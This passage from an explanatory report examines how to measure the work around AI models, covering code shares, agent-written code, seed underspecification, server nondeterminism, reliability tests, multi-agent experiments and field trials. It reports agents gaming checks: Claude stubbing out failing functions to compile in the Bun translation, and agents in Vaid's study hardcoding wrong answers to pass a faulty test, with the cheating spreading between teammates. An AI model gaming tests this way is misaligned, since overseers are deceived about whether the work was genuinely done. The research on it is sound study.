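The total also depends on how much of the underlying software is counted. Claude Code runs on Bun, a program that executes JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Bun had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, when it was still written in the programming language Zig. Including those lines would cut the share of decision logic from 1.6% to about 0.8%. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, although that figure may include comments. Translating Bun could therefore have changed the model's apparent share of the system even if users noticed no difference.

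The small share is partly a design choice. Claude Code leaves planning to the model, whereas developers using LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, write out the possible steps in code. As models improve, a company may delete planning code that it no longer needs. The share of decision logic would then fall because the model was doing more, although people usually take a low percentage to mean that the model does little.

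Some of the surrounding code exists because of how people behave. Liu and colleagues report that when Anthropic found users approving 93% of permission requests, it set boundaries within which the agent could work without asking, rather than add more warnings that people would stop reading. One attentive tester in a proof of concept would probably have read every request, so the test would not have shown that this code was needed.

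### Hours of work

Working time is the closest of these measures to what people mean by "most of the work", but it has the weakest evidence. A platform like TFX logs how long a machine spends on each step, but not the time an engineer spends finding out which team owns a column of data.

AI developers have begun to estimate how their staff spend their time, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has a section on it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the company tallied contributions in workweeks, and that OpenAI considers the tally a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of hours. In the tally, contributions to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. But the tally sorts work by research area, so it can't be used to separate work on a model from work on the code around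 it. OpenAI would also be a poor source for that ratio, because its main product is the model.

An ordinary company could ask its staff to record their hours by project stage, but some of the work would be hard to classify. For example, an analyst might spend a week finding out why the count of recent payments helps the model in testing but not in live use. If the analyst starts by working on the model and ends up working on a cache, the week doesn't fit under a single stage.

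A survey's estimate of how much working time comes after the proof of concept would depend on which projects it covered. Suppose a company runs ten proofs of concept that take 200 hours each, and one of them goes live after another 1,800 hours of work. The work after the proof of concept makes up 90% of the hours in the successful project, but 47% of the hours across all ten. Engineers who maintain live systems are likely to remember the first figure, while a manager who pays for all ten projects should care more about the second. Neither figure separates work on the model from work on the rest of the system, since a proof of concept includes data preparation and deployment may include retraining.

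### When agents write the surrounding code

Code has become much cheaper to write since the Google study. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used AI agents, up to about 64 copies of Claude at once, to translate it from Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or some 750 working days in total.

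Sumner works at Anthropic and used one of its unreleased models, so he has a conflict of interest, but people do use the resulting software. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing evidence that it was running the new version.

If agents could produce all the code around the model at this rate, the number of lines would be almost useless as a measure of effort. That code might even grow while people spent less time on it.

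But the Bun translation was unusually easy to check. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Bun already had tests containing more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions, and the agents could keep fixing failures until every test passed. A bank has no such reference program or tests for much of its fraud system. Ordinary tests don't fail when another team corrects its risk ratings for petrol stations, or when a cache falls ten minutes behind.

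Even with so many tests, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a line inside a debugging check that added a file to a list. In Zig, that line ran in every version of the program, but the Rust compiler removed the whole check, including the line, from the release version. This broke a feature for some users of the release version, while developers running the debugging version saw nothing wrong. The agents could also meet a goal without doing the work. When Sumner told Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders, so he had to change the instructions.

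Most of the calendar time came after the code was written. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, and the team then went through 11 rounds of security review and set up continuous automated testing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. When he published his account on 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the new version was still available to the public only as a preview. The team was also fixing old bugs in those weeks, so not all of that time went to checking the translation.

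OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are much better at some of the surrounding work than at the rest. According to EconoTimes, from 1 August to 18 October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Unlike counts of lines of code and computing, these success rates give a rough measure of difficulty, though for agents rather than people.

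The 25% figure may be too pessimistic for a bank. OpenAI's serving code has to run some of the largest models in the world, while a bank may need only a modest service that scores payments. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and those tasks may be harder in one area than in another. Overall success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI notes that researchers may have changed what they assigned.

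How much time agents save depends on how long people take to check their work. Let p be the agent's success rate and c the time needed to check a result, as a fraction of the time needed to do the task by hand. If a failed attempt is useless and someone has to start again, then

human time with an agent = (c + 1 − p) × human time without one

The agent saves time only if its success rate, p, is greater than c, the time needed to check its work as a fraction of the time needed to do the task. Suppose checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task. At a success rate of 79%, human time falls to 46% of its previous level, and at 25%, the agent saves no time. If a team spent 100 hours on monitoring and 100 on serving code, using the agent for monitoring at the 79% success rate would cut monitoring to 46 hours and raise serving code from 50% to 68% of the total. Help Net Security's *OpenAI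 just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* similarly reports that tasks that are difficult to automate make up a growing share of OpenAI researchers' work.

A good test suite lowers c, which is why the Bun translation went quickly. Output that looks right but is wrong raises c, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop".

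AI agents are taking over work on models as well as on the code around them. If they speed up both kinds of work equally, the ratio between the two stays the same, so the surrounding code will not necessarily become the smaller part of the work soon. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's own AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The figure comes from an index that weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

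The same article describes a case in which Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. At a bank, an engineer would need to know what the payment data should look like to answer that question properly, and learning that may take longer than writing the repair.

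## Controlled experiments on models, serving software and groups of agents

Researchers can measure how much one part of a system affects the results by changing that part and holding everything else fixed. Counts of code or hours don't measure this. An experiment might change the random numbers used in training, the load on a server or the number of agents that share a task. Some of these changes barely move a model's ordinary test score, so a proof of concept doesn't reveal their effects.

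### Retraining with a different seed

Training a neural network starts from random numbers, generated from a value called the seed. Suppose the bank trains its fraud detector ten times on the same payments, changing only the seed. All ten versions might score the same in testing, so the bank would pick one more or less at random. But one version might rely mostly on the time of day and another on the merchant, and this would not affect their performance until the bank entered a country where people shop late.

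D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. The same distribution shift can then make one of these models much worse and hardly affect another, and you can't tell from the held-out scores which will be affected. If distribution shift were the whole problem, all the models would get worse by about the same amount.

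Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. In the first weeks almost everyone can still catch it, so infections grow exponentially:

growth rate = β − 1/D

Early case counts can be used to estimate only the difference β − 1/D, which is the growth rate. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population has the disease when D = 10, compared with less than 5% when D = 2.

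A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, and many different settings of them can perform equally well on test data but differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times with different random seeds. On ordinary test photos, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A larger classifier trained on far more data averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photos, but on photos with altered contrast its accuracy varied more from seed to seed than the smaller classifier's.

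They found the same problem in a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the seed for the last stage of training, then tested them on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions' scores varied more on these images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test, and the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two versions gave probabilities that were equally trustworthy on the four familiar types of camera but clearly not on the new type. A clinic with the new camera would get a better or worse tool depending on the arbitrary choice of seed.

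In their medical records case, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used three types of network, with five seeds for each. All 15 versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But hospitals do most routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones at other hours for patients who need closer watching. A model can therefore learn from the time of a test as well as its result, and what it learns from timing could fail in a hospital with a different routine. D'Amour and colleagues changed the timing and number of blood tests in the test data, and concluded that the training process does not determine how much a model relies on such signals.

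Test scores were a poor predictor of which version would perform best under changed conditions. In a genetics example with 1,000 models, the rank correlation between performance on British patients and on patients from other populations was only 0.135. It is therefore better to test several retrained versions under the expected conditions, such as with the new camera, before choosing one. However, the researchers picked their stress tests to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such conditions occur in deployment.

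These experiments are dated, since the largest language model that D'Amour and colleagues retrained had 340 million parameters. A company that rents a model today cannot choose its random seed, but it still has to choose between models with similar scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on simple questions, arranged in groups of four similar ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 86% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 84%. When a model had to answer every question in a group correctly every time, the two were still within about a point of each other on mathematics, images and spatial questions, but on reasoning and language Claude scored 82% and Gemini 49%. A company that chose by overall score would have missed this gap, though the reasoning and language comparison rests on only 18 groups of questions and the two models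 differ in much more than a seed.

### Models that get older

A company usually deploys one version of a model and leaves it running for a while. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's error changes as the model ages. The researchers paired four kinds of model with 32 datasets, for 128 pairs in all, and compared each model's error at different ages with its error just after training. Quality declined over time in 91% of the pairs.

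Some models got worse gradually and occasionally recovered a little. Others deteriorated abruptly or became steadily less predictable, even though the data they were predicting grew slowly and regularly. Vela and colleagues argue that changes in the data alone can't explain the decline, since some models follow a changing process very well. A bank that monitors only its inputs could therefore miss it. Yearly retraining might suit a model that declines gradually but be much too infrequent for one that collapses in its fourth month.

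The 91% is a share of model-dataset pairs, and the results for four models that share a dataset are not independent. If the decline depended only on the dataset, the result would amount to 29 datasets out of 32. Even if those were a random sample of all datasets, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 97%. The figure also counts mild and severe declines alike. The experiment followed models as they aged without maintenance, whereas a company like Ant Financial retrains its fraud model on a fixed schedule, so the 91% is not the share of deployed models that fail.

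The developer of a rented language model may also withdraw it. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash in the summer of 2026 to help select their questions, but had to leave it out of the main test because Google had by then retired it and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A bank in that position would have test results for a model that no longer handles its requests.

### Why a busy server changes the answer

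A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. On nearly all commercial services, the same prompt can still produce different answers at this setting, although the answers should be identical.

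In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that a language model's answers to the same prompt can vary mainly because the load on the server keeps changing. A common theory blamed the way graphics chips do sums in parallel, since the result could depend on which part of the chip finished first. The company replied that a typical run of a language model usually has no step where this matters.

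maximalfocus (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary with the same title as the original, sets out the steps. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order in which the chip adds the numbers, and the order affects the result because computers round after each addition.

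A computer that keeps only three digits can get two answers for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4, depending on the order of addition. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are tiny, but they accumulate over many additions. If "blocked" and "declined" have almost equal scores for the next word of a case note, a tiny difference can determine which one the model writes. The model then continues from that word, so the rest of the note may change too.

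Engineers can prevent this by writing the arithmetic programs to add in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs on ordinary software. With the altered programs, the outputs all matched, but the runs needed about 34% more computing. Morph sells a tool that makes predictable edits to code, so it has an interest in making variation look serious. A single changed word is enough to make an output count as different, so the 80 versions may well have contained the same facts.

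Sometimes the variation changes the answer itself. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested language models on two-option questions about made-up words, asking each question three times at temperature zero. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer all three times on only 32% of the questions in one experiment and 36% in another. Tossing a coin would give 25%. The most consistent model gave matching answers on only 49% to 58% of the questions, even though it ran on the researchers' own computer, away from other customers, so server load cannot explain all of the variation. Most business questions are less of a toss-up for a model than questions about invented words, so the answers to them may vary less.

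For the bank, this mainly makes faults harder to investigate. If an investigator complains that a note left out a payment, an engineer who reruns the same prompt that evening, on a quieter server, may get a note that includes it. That gives the bank another reason to follow Dingler's advice and record every call, along with the note it returned.

Providers can introduce larger differences through quantization, which means storing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. Quantization makes the model cheaper to run, but two companies serving the same published model may round it differently and so give different answers, even when their customers choose identical settings. A bank that ran its proof of concept with one provider should repeat the test before moving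 to a cheaper one.

### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues measured how often models make mistakes on easy questions, using 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has one question and three slight variations that need the same skill. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

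The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions four times. The same five models averaged 86% on that score, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The stricter score is very sensitive to occasional mistakes. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, drawn at random, are all right is

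C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. With one mistake in six, this is 5/15, or a third. The score for a group multiplies the results for its four questions. A model with one wrong answer out of 24 therefore scores 33% on that group, although 96% of its answers were right.

Even so, the best models had higher strict scores than their single-try scores would suggest. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread evenly at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have produced a strict score of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. It reached 92.4% because it got the same few questions wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes failed. A bank can catch a constant failure by testing the right case once, but a model that fails a case only sometimes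 can pass that test and then fail in live use.

Rewording a question sometimes changed whether models answered it correctly. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any mistakes had them on only one of the four questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused almost no mistakes. Passing one test case is therefore only weak evidence that a model will pass a similar case with different details, and the bank would learn little about the eleventh alert from its ten pasted ones.

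Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and a company can save money by turning it down. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score fell by only 3 points, to 94.9%, but its strict score fell by 18 points, to 74.3%. A team that compared only single-try scores could easily decide that the cheaper setting was good enough. On Gemini 4 Carbon, extra reasoning raised the strict score by 42 points in mathematics but by only 3 points in vision, and errors in reading images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

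Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% is not an estimate of reliability in ordinary work. It is also unclear whether people would do better. Four people tried one question from each group, without calculators or other aids, and got 91% right, below the single-try scores of the best models. Nobody checked whether the same person could get all 16 answers right. The test also leaves out the harness, which could catch some mistakes by checking each answer, and long tasks, where small error rates add up.

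### Cheating that spreads between agents

A company that is happy with one agent may go on to run dozens, which may behave differently together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by making the program return the wrong answer the test expected.

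Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team given an empty record without it. An engineer could easily add such a sentence to a harness without expecting it to change the agents' behavior.

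Once the record contained teammates' work, that work affected whether agents cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated (34%). One explanation is that agents took a method from the record as well as permission, since the cheat was the only code they could see that passed.

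The timing of a warning mattered a lot. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test before the system had accepted the cheat, 20% of its teammates went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the same warning came afterwards. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Handing the work to a new agent also seems to help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

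Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, 30% of the other agents were cheating after a few rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and agents without one cheated 2% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid controlled the planted cheater but not which of the other agents cheated. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, and on a second problem no agent cheated in 3,055 sessions.

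About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so most of these percentages describe that model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a test that honest work could not pass. In ordinary work an honest program can usually pass, so an agent has much less reason to copy a cheat. But tests at real companies contain mistakes, and a trial with one agent on a well-checked problem would not show what a team of agents does when a test is faulty.

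### Teams in which nobody tests the whole system

Agents can also do worse in a team without breaking any rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. Both had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the cost goal was to spend an average of at most $1,000 per patient.

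No program could meet both the detection goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 with no false alarms would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, and between 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator could not have predicted how a team would behave from the model's general ability or from a team's results on another task.

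Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the sepsis gap on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and each coder worked on its own part. Compared with single agents, the teams less often ran the finished program on real data, less often noticed that it was missing sick patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the average gap across the five models from 24 points to 4. The researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news recommender, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap.

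Having agents review each other's work, or giving them a group chat, did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anybody's code. On the sepsis task, a team organized this way caught a share of cases 32 percentage points higher than the ordinary team's and slightly higher than a single agent's.

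Because the goals conflict, a program that missed more sepsis cases also cost less. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents gave up and can't show that teams build worse software in general. It also covers only Claude models, and no human looked at the program before it counted as finished, as somebody in a hospital presumably would.

### Agents that work for different people

All the agents in the sepsis team worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person but have to share something, such as a budget or a calendar. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. Here are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of their four simulated settings, with agents that could send each other messages:

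| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers merging code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic, with facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

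The computing budget is the clearest case of a problem that grows with scale. As teams went from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The larger teams had different jobs, so size may not be the only reason for the drop, but anyone who tested only 4 agents would have been far too optimistic about 16. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every size.

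In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. The agents passed the request on in at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking. But the agent that placed the order had seen the message in only 47% to 67% of those runs, because the software let it check out before reading its messages.

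Paliskara and colleagues then blocked checkout until the agent had read everything, and reran the cases that had failed. With Opus 5, 73% of them succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without any change, so the block accounts for about 28 percentage points. When a company fixes a fault and a failed case then works, it might have worked without the fix.

A group can also do badly when each agent chooses sensibly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to choose between services, and each agent's prompt contained a random number. With two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate whether everyone in a group had the same number or each had a different one. Yet the groups with different numbers left less capacity unused, a difference that testing one agent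 at a time would not reveal. This can happen if agents with the same number all react to it in the same way. Suppose each agent picks service A half the time. If the agents choose separately, about half of the nine will usually pick A, but if they all react alike, either all nine will pick it or none will.

The coordinator in *Worse Together* saw everyone's requests, an advantage that companies often can't arrange. Patients from different families, or customers of different banks, may not share an agent. The agents never saw the values used to score their work, and had to infer from each user's message which jobs mattered most. They also could not ask a person to settle a dispute, which is how most offices resolve conflicts over a shared calendar.

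Tests like these take far more compute than a proof of concept with a single agent. Running 74 of the scenarios once each with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens.

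## Trials and follow-up studies of models in real use

Studies of models in real use measure results that a company or hospital cares about, such as how many customers book a room or how many mistakes doctors make, whereas controlled experiments use stored data or simulated tasks. In the most informative studies of real use, researchers decide at random who gets the model. Differences between people, such as age or experience, then tend to even out across large groups, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the model.

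### Better scores without more bookings

Booking.com routinely tests its models this way. In 2019 Bernardi and colleagues at the company published lessons from about 150 models that customers had used. One lesson is that model performance is "not strongly correlated with business performance", in the words of a newsletter summary, machinelearningatscale's *#10 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*. Bernardi and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found a correlation of −0.1 (90% confidence interval −0.45 to 0.27) between the gain in offline score and the gain in a business measure from A/B tests.

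Noise in the A/B tests can't fully explain the low correlation between offline scores and business gains. If the true correlation were 0.8 and half the variation in the measured gains were noise, the measured correlation would be about 0.57 (0.8 × √0.5), well above the top of the interval. But the comparison covered only models good enough to go live, so a team could still have been right to use offline scores to reject its worst candidates.

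*150 successful machine learning models* (Colyer, 2019), another summary of the paper, lists the paper's possible explanations. Better predictions may no longer add business value. A team may have improved only a stand-in for that value, such as clicks. Customers may find very accurate recommendations unsettling. Or the old and new models may agree so often that few customers notice a difference.

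*Learning to Match* (2018), an earlier Booking.com paper, illustrates that last explanation with a yes-or-no prediction that an old model gets right 80% of the time and a new one 90%. If the new model makes no new mistakes, the two differ on 10% of cases. They can differ on at most 30%, and nothing changes for customers in the remaining cases.

Suppose 11% of visitors book after a right prediction and 10% after a wrong one. If a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, the share of visitors who book rises from 10.8% to 10.9%. An A/B test would need about 1.5 million visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the next version raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, the difference halves and the test needs four times as many visitors. *Learning to Match* adds that a model has more chances to matter if it chooses among many possible answers or makes a new prediction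 for every search.

A more accurate model can also be slower, and an offline test would show only the better accuracy. Booking.com deliberately slowed its site for randomly chosen visitors and found that about 30% more delay reduced bookings by about 0.5%. In the example above, the new model raised bookings by about 0.9%, so a slowdown of that size would cancel more than half of the gain.

More recent figures from the rental site Airbnb show a similar gap. *High Precision Audience Expansion via Extreme Classification in a Two-Sided Marketplace* (2026) describes a model that chooses which areas of the map to search for a guest. Compared with the old system, the precision of its locations rose by 11.01%, while the number of people who booked and didn't cancel rose by 0.17%. The two percentages measure different things and can't be compared directly. The increase in bookers, one extra for every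 590, is probably worth a lot to a company of that size, but nobody could have predicted it from the increase in precision.

An early win in an A/B test may not last either. In *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025), Booking.com engineers compared live models with simple, cheap alternatives using non-inferiority tests, which check whether the alternative is worse by more than a small margin. In most cases the alternative passed, although the live models had beaten simple baselines when they were new.

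The engineers concluded that the models had degraded. This fits the decline with age that Vela and colleagues measured, but some of the original wins may have been due to chance, and a small remaining advantage could be hidden within the margin. In any case, it makes sense to repeat the comparison from time to time. Retraining may also take less time than a team assumes. One Booking.com team cut its training time from 7 hours to less than one without losing performance.

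### Where a chatbot's correct answers went

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice have to do more than Booking.com's customers do with a recommendation, because they must describe their symptoms, understand the reply and decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind of use with 1,298 adults in the UK.

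Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

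The table gives the share of cases with at least one relevant condition at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups didn't differ significantly on the course of action, and about 43% of all answers were right.

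Some participants never gave the model all the information it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of that information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

Participants also left relevant conditions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. Part of the drop in the table comes from the shorter lists, since someone who names fewer conditions has fewer chances to name a relevant one.

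Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the trial, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". But even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

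Ordinary tests did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where participants scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results in a given scenario were unrelated to those of real people. A company that tests its assistant on simulated customers could therefore overestimate its average performance and misjudge which cases are difficult.

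The trial itself differed from real use because participants asked about made-up scenarios, as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) points out. Someone with a real headache knows exactly how it feels, but is probably also more frightened than a participant. The researchers also replaced 98 participants because a technical fault stopped the models from replying. Replacing them makes sense in a study of advice, but the same fault in a live service would leave customers without an answer.

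The data come from August to October 2024, and today's models are much better. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. A model could reduce the first loss by asking better questions and the second by giving a single clear recommendation, but higher exam scores alone would not reduce either.

### Clinicians who had to learn to use the warnings

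Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reads the patient's record directly, so no one has to describe the symptoms to it. It sends the record to GPT-4o as the clinician fills it in and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing but is free to ignore the advice. Clinicians had to click a button to use Penda's earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

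*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the new version in almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to it. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors.

The error rates in the table are for the main study period, which began on 1 March 2025, and are derived from the reductions that Korom and colleagues reported. Penda started actively coaching clinicians to use the tool in that period.

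| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Reduction before coaching | Reduction with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 28% | 19% | 17% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 4% | 13% |

Penda had noticed that clinicians often ignored good advice. It counted the visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in shadow mode, recording warnings they didn't see. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, which suggests that seeing the warnings made little difference.

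Managers then explained the tool's strengths and limits, coached people individually, and showed clinicians how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%.

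Penda's staff had already learned that a warning was of little use once the clinician had explained the treatment to the patient, since it is awkward to take advice back. By watching clinicians at work, they found that many warnings arrived too late because the live system was making far more simultaneous calls to the model than it had in testing. In addition to the coaching, engineers rewrote the software so that the average reply took less than three seconds.

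The improvement between the two periods is also uncertain. If the tool's true effect on treatment errors had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. For diagnosis errors, it would do so about 18% of the time. The tool reduced errors in ordering tests by less after coaching began. Penda randomised access to the tool but not the coaching, so the study gives good evidence that the tool reduced recorded errors and weaker evidence that coaching made it work better.

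The ratings came from written records, so a tool that reminds clinicians to write more could improve a visit's rating without improving the care. Doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want an independent trial. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% of the other patients said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

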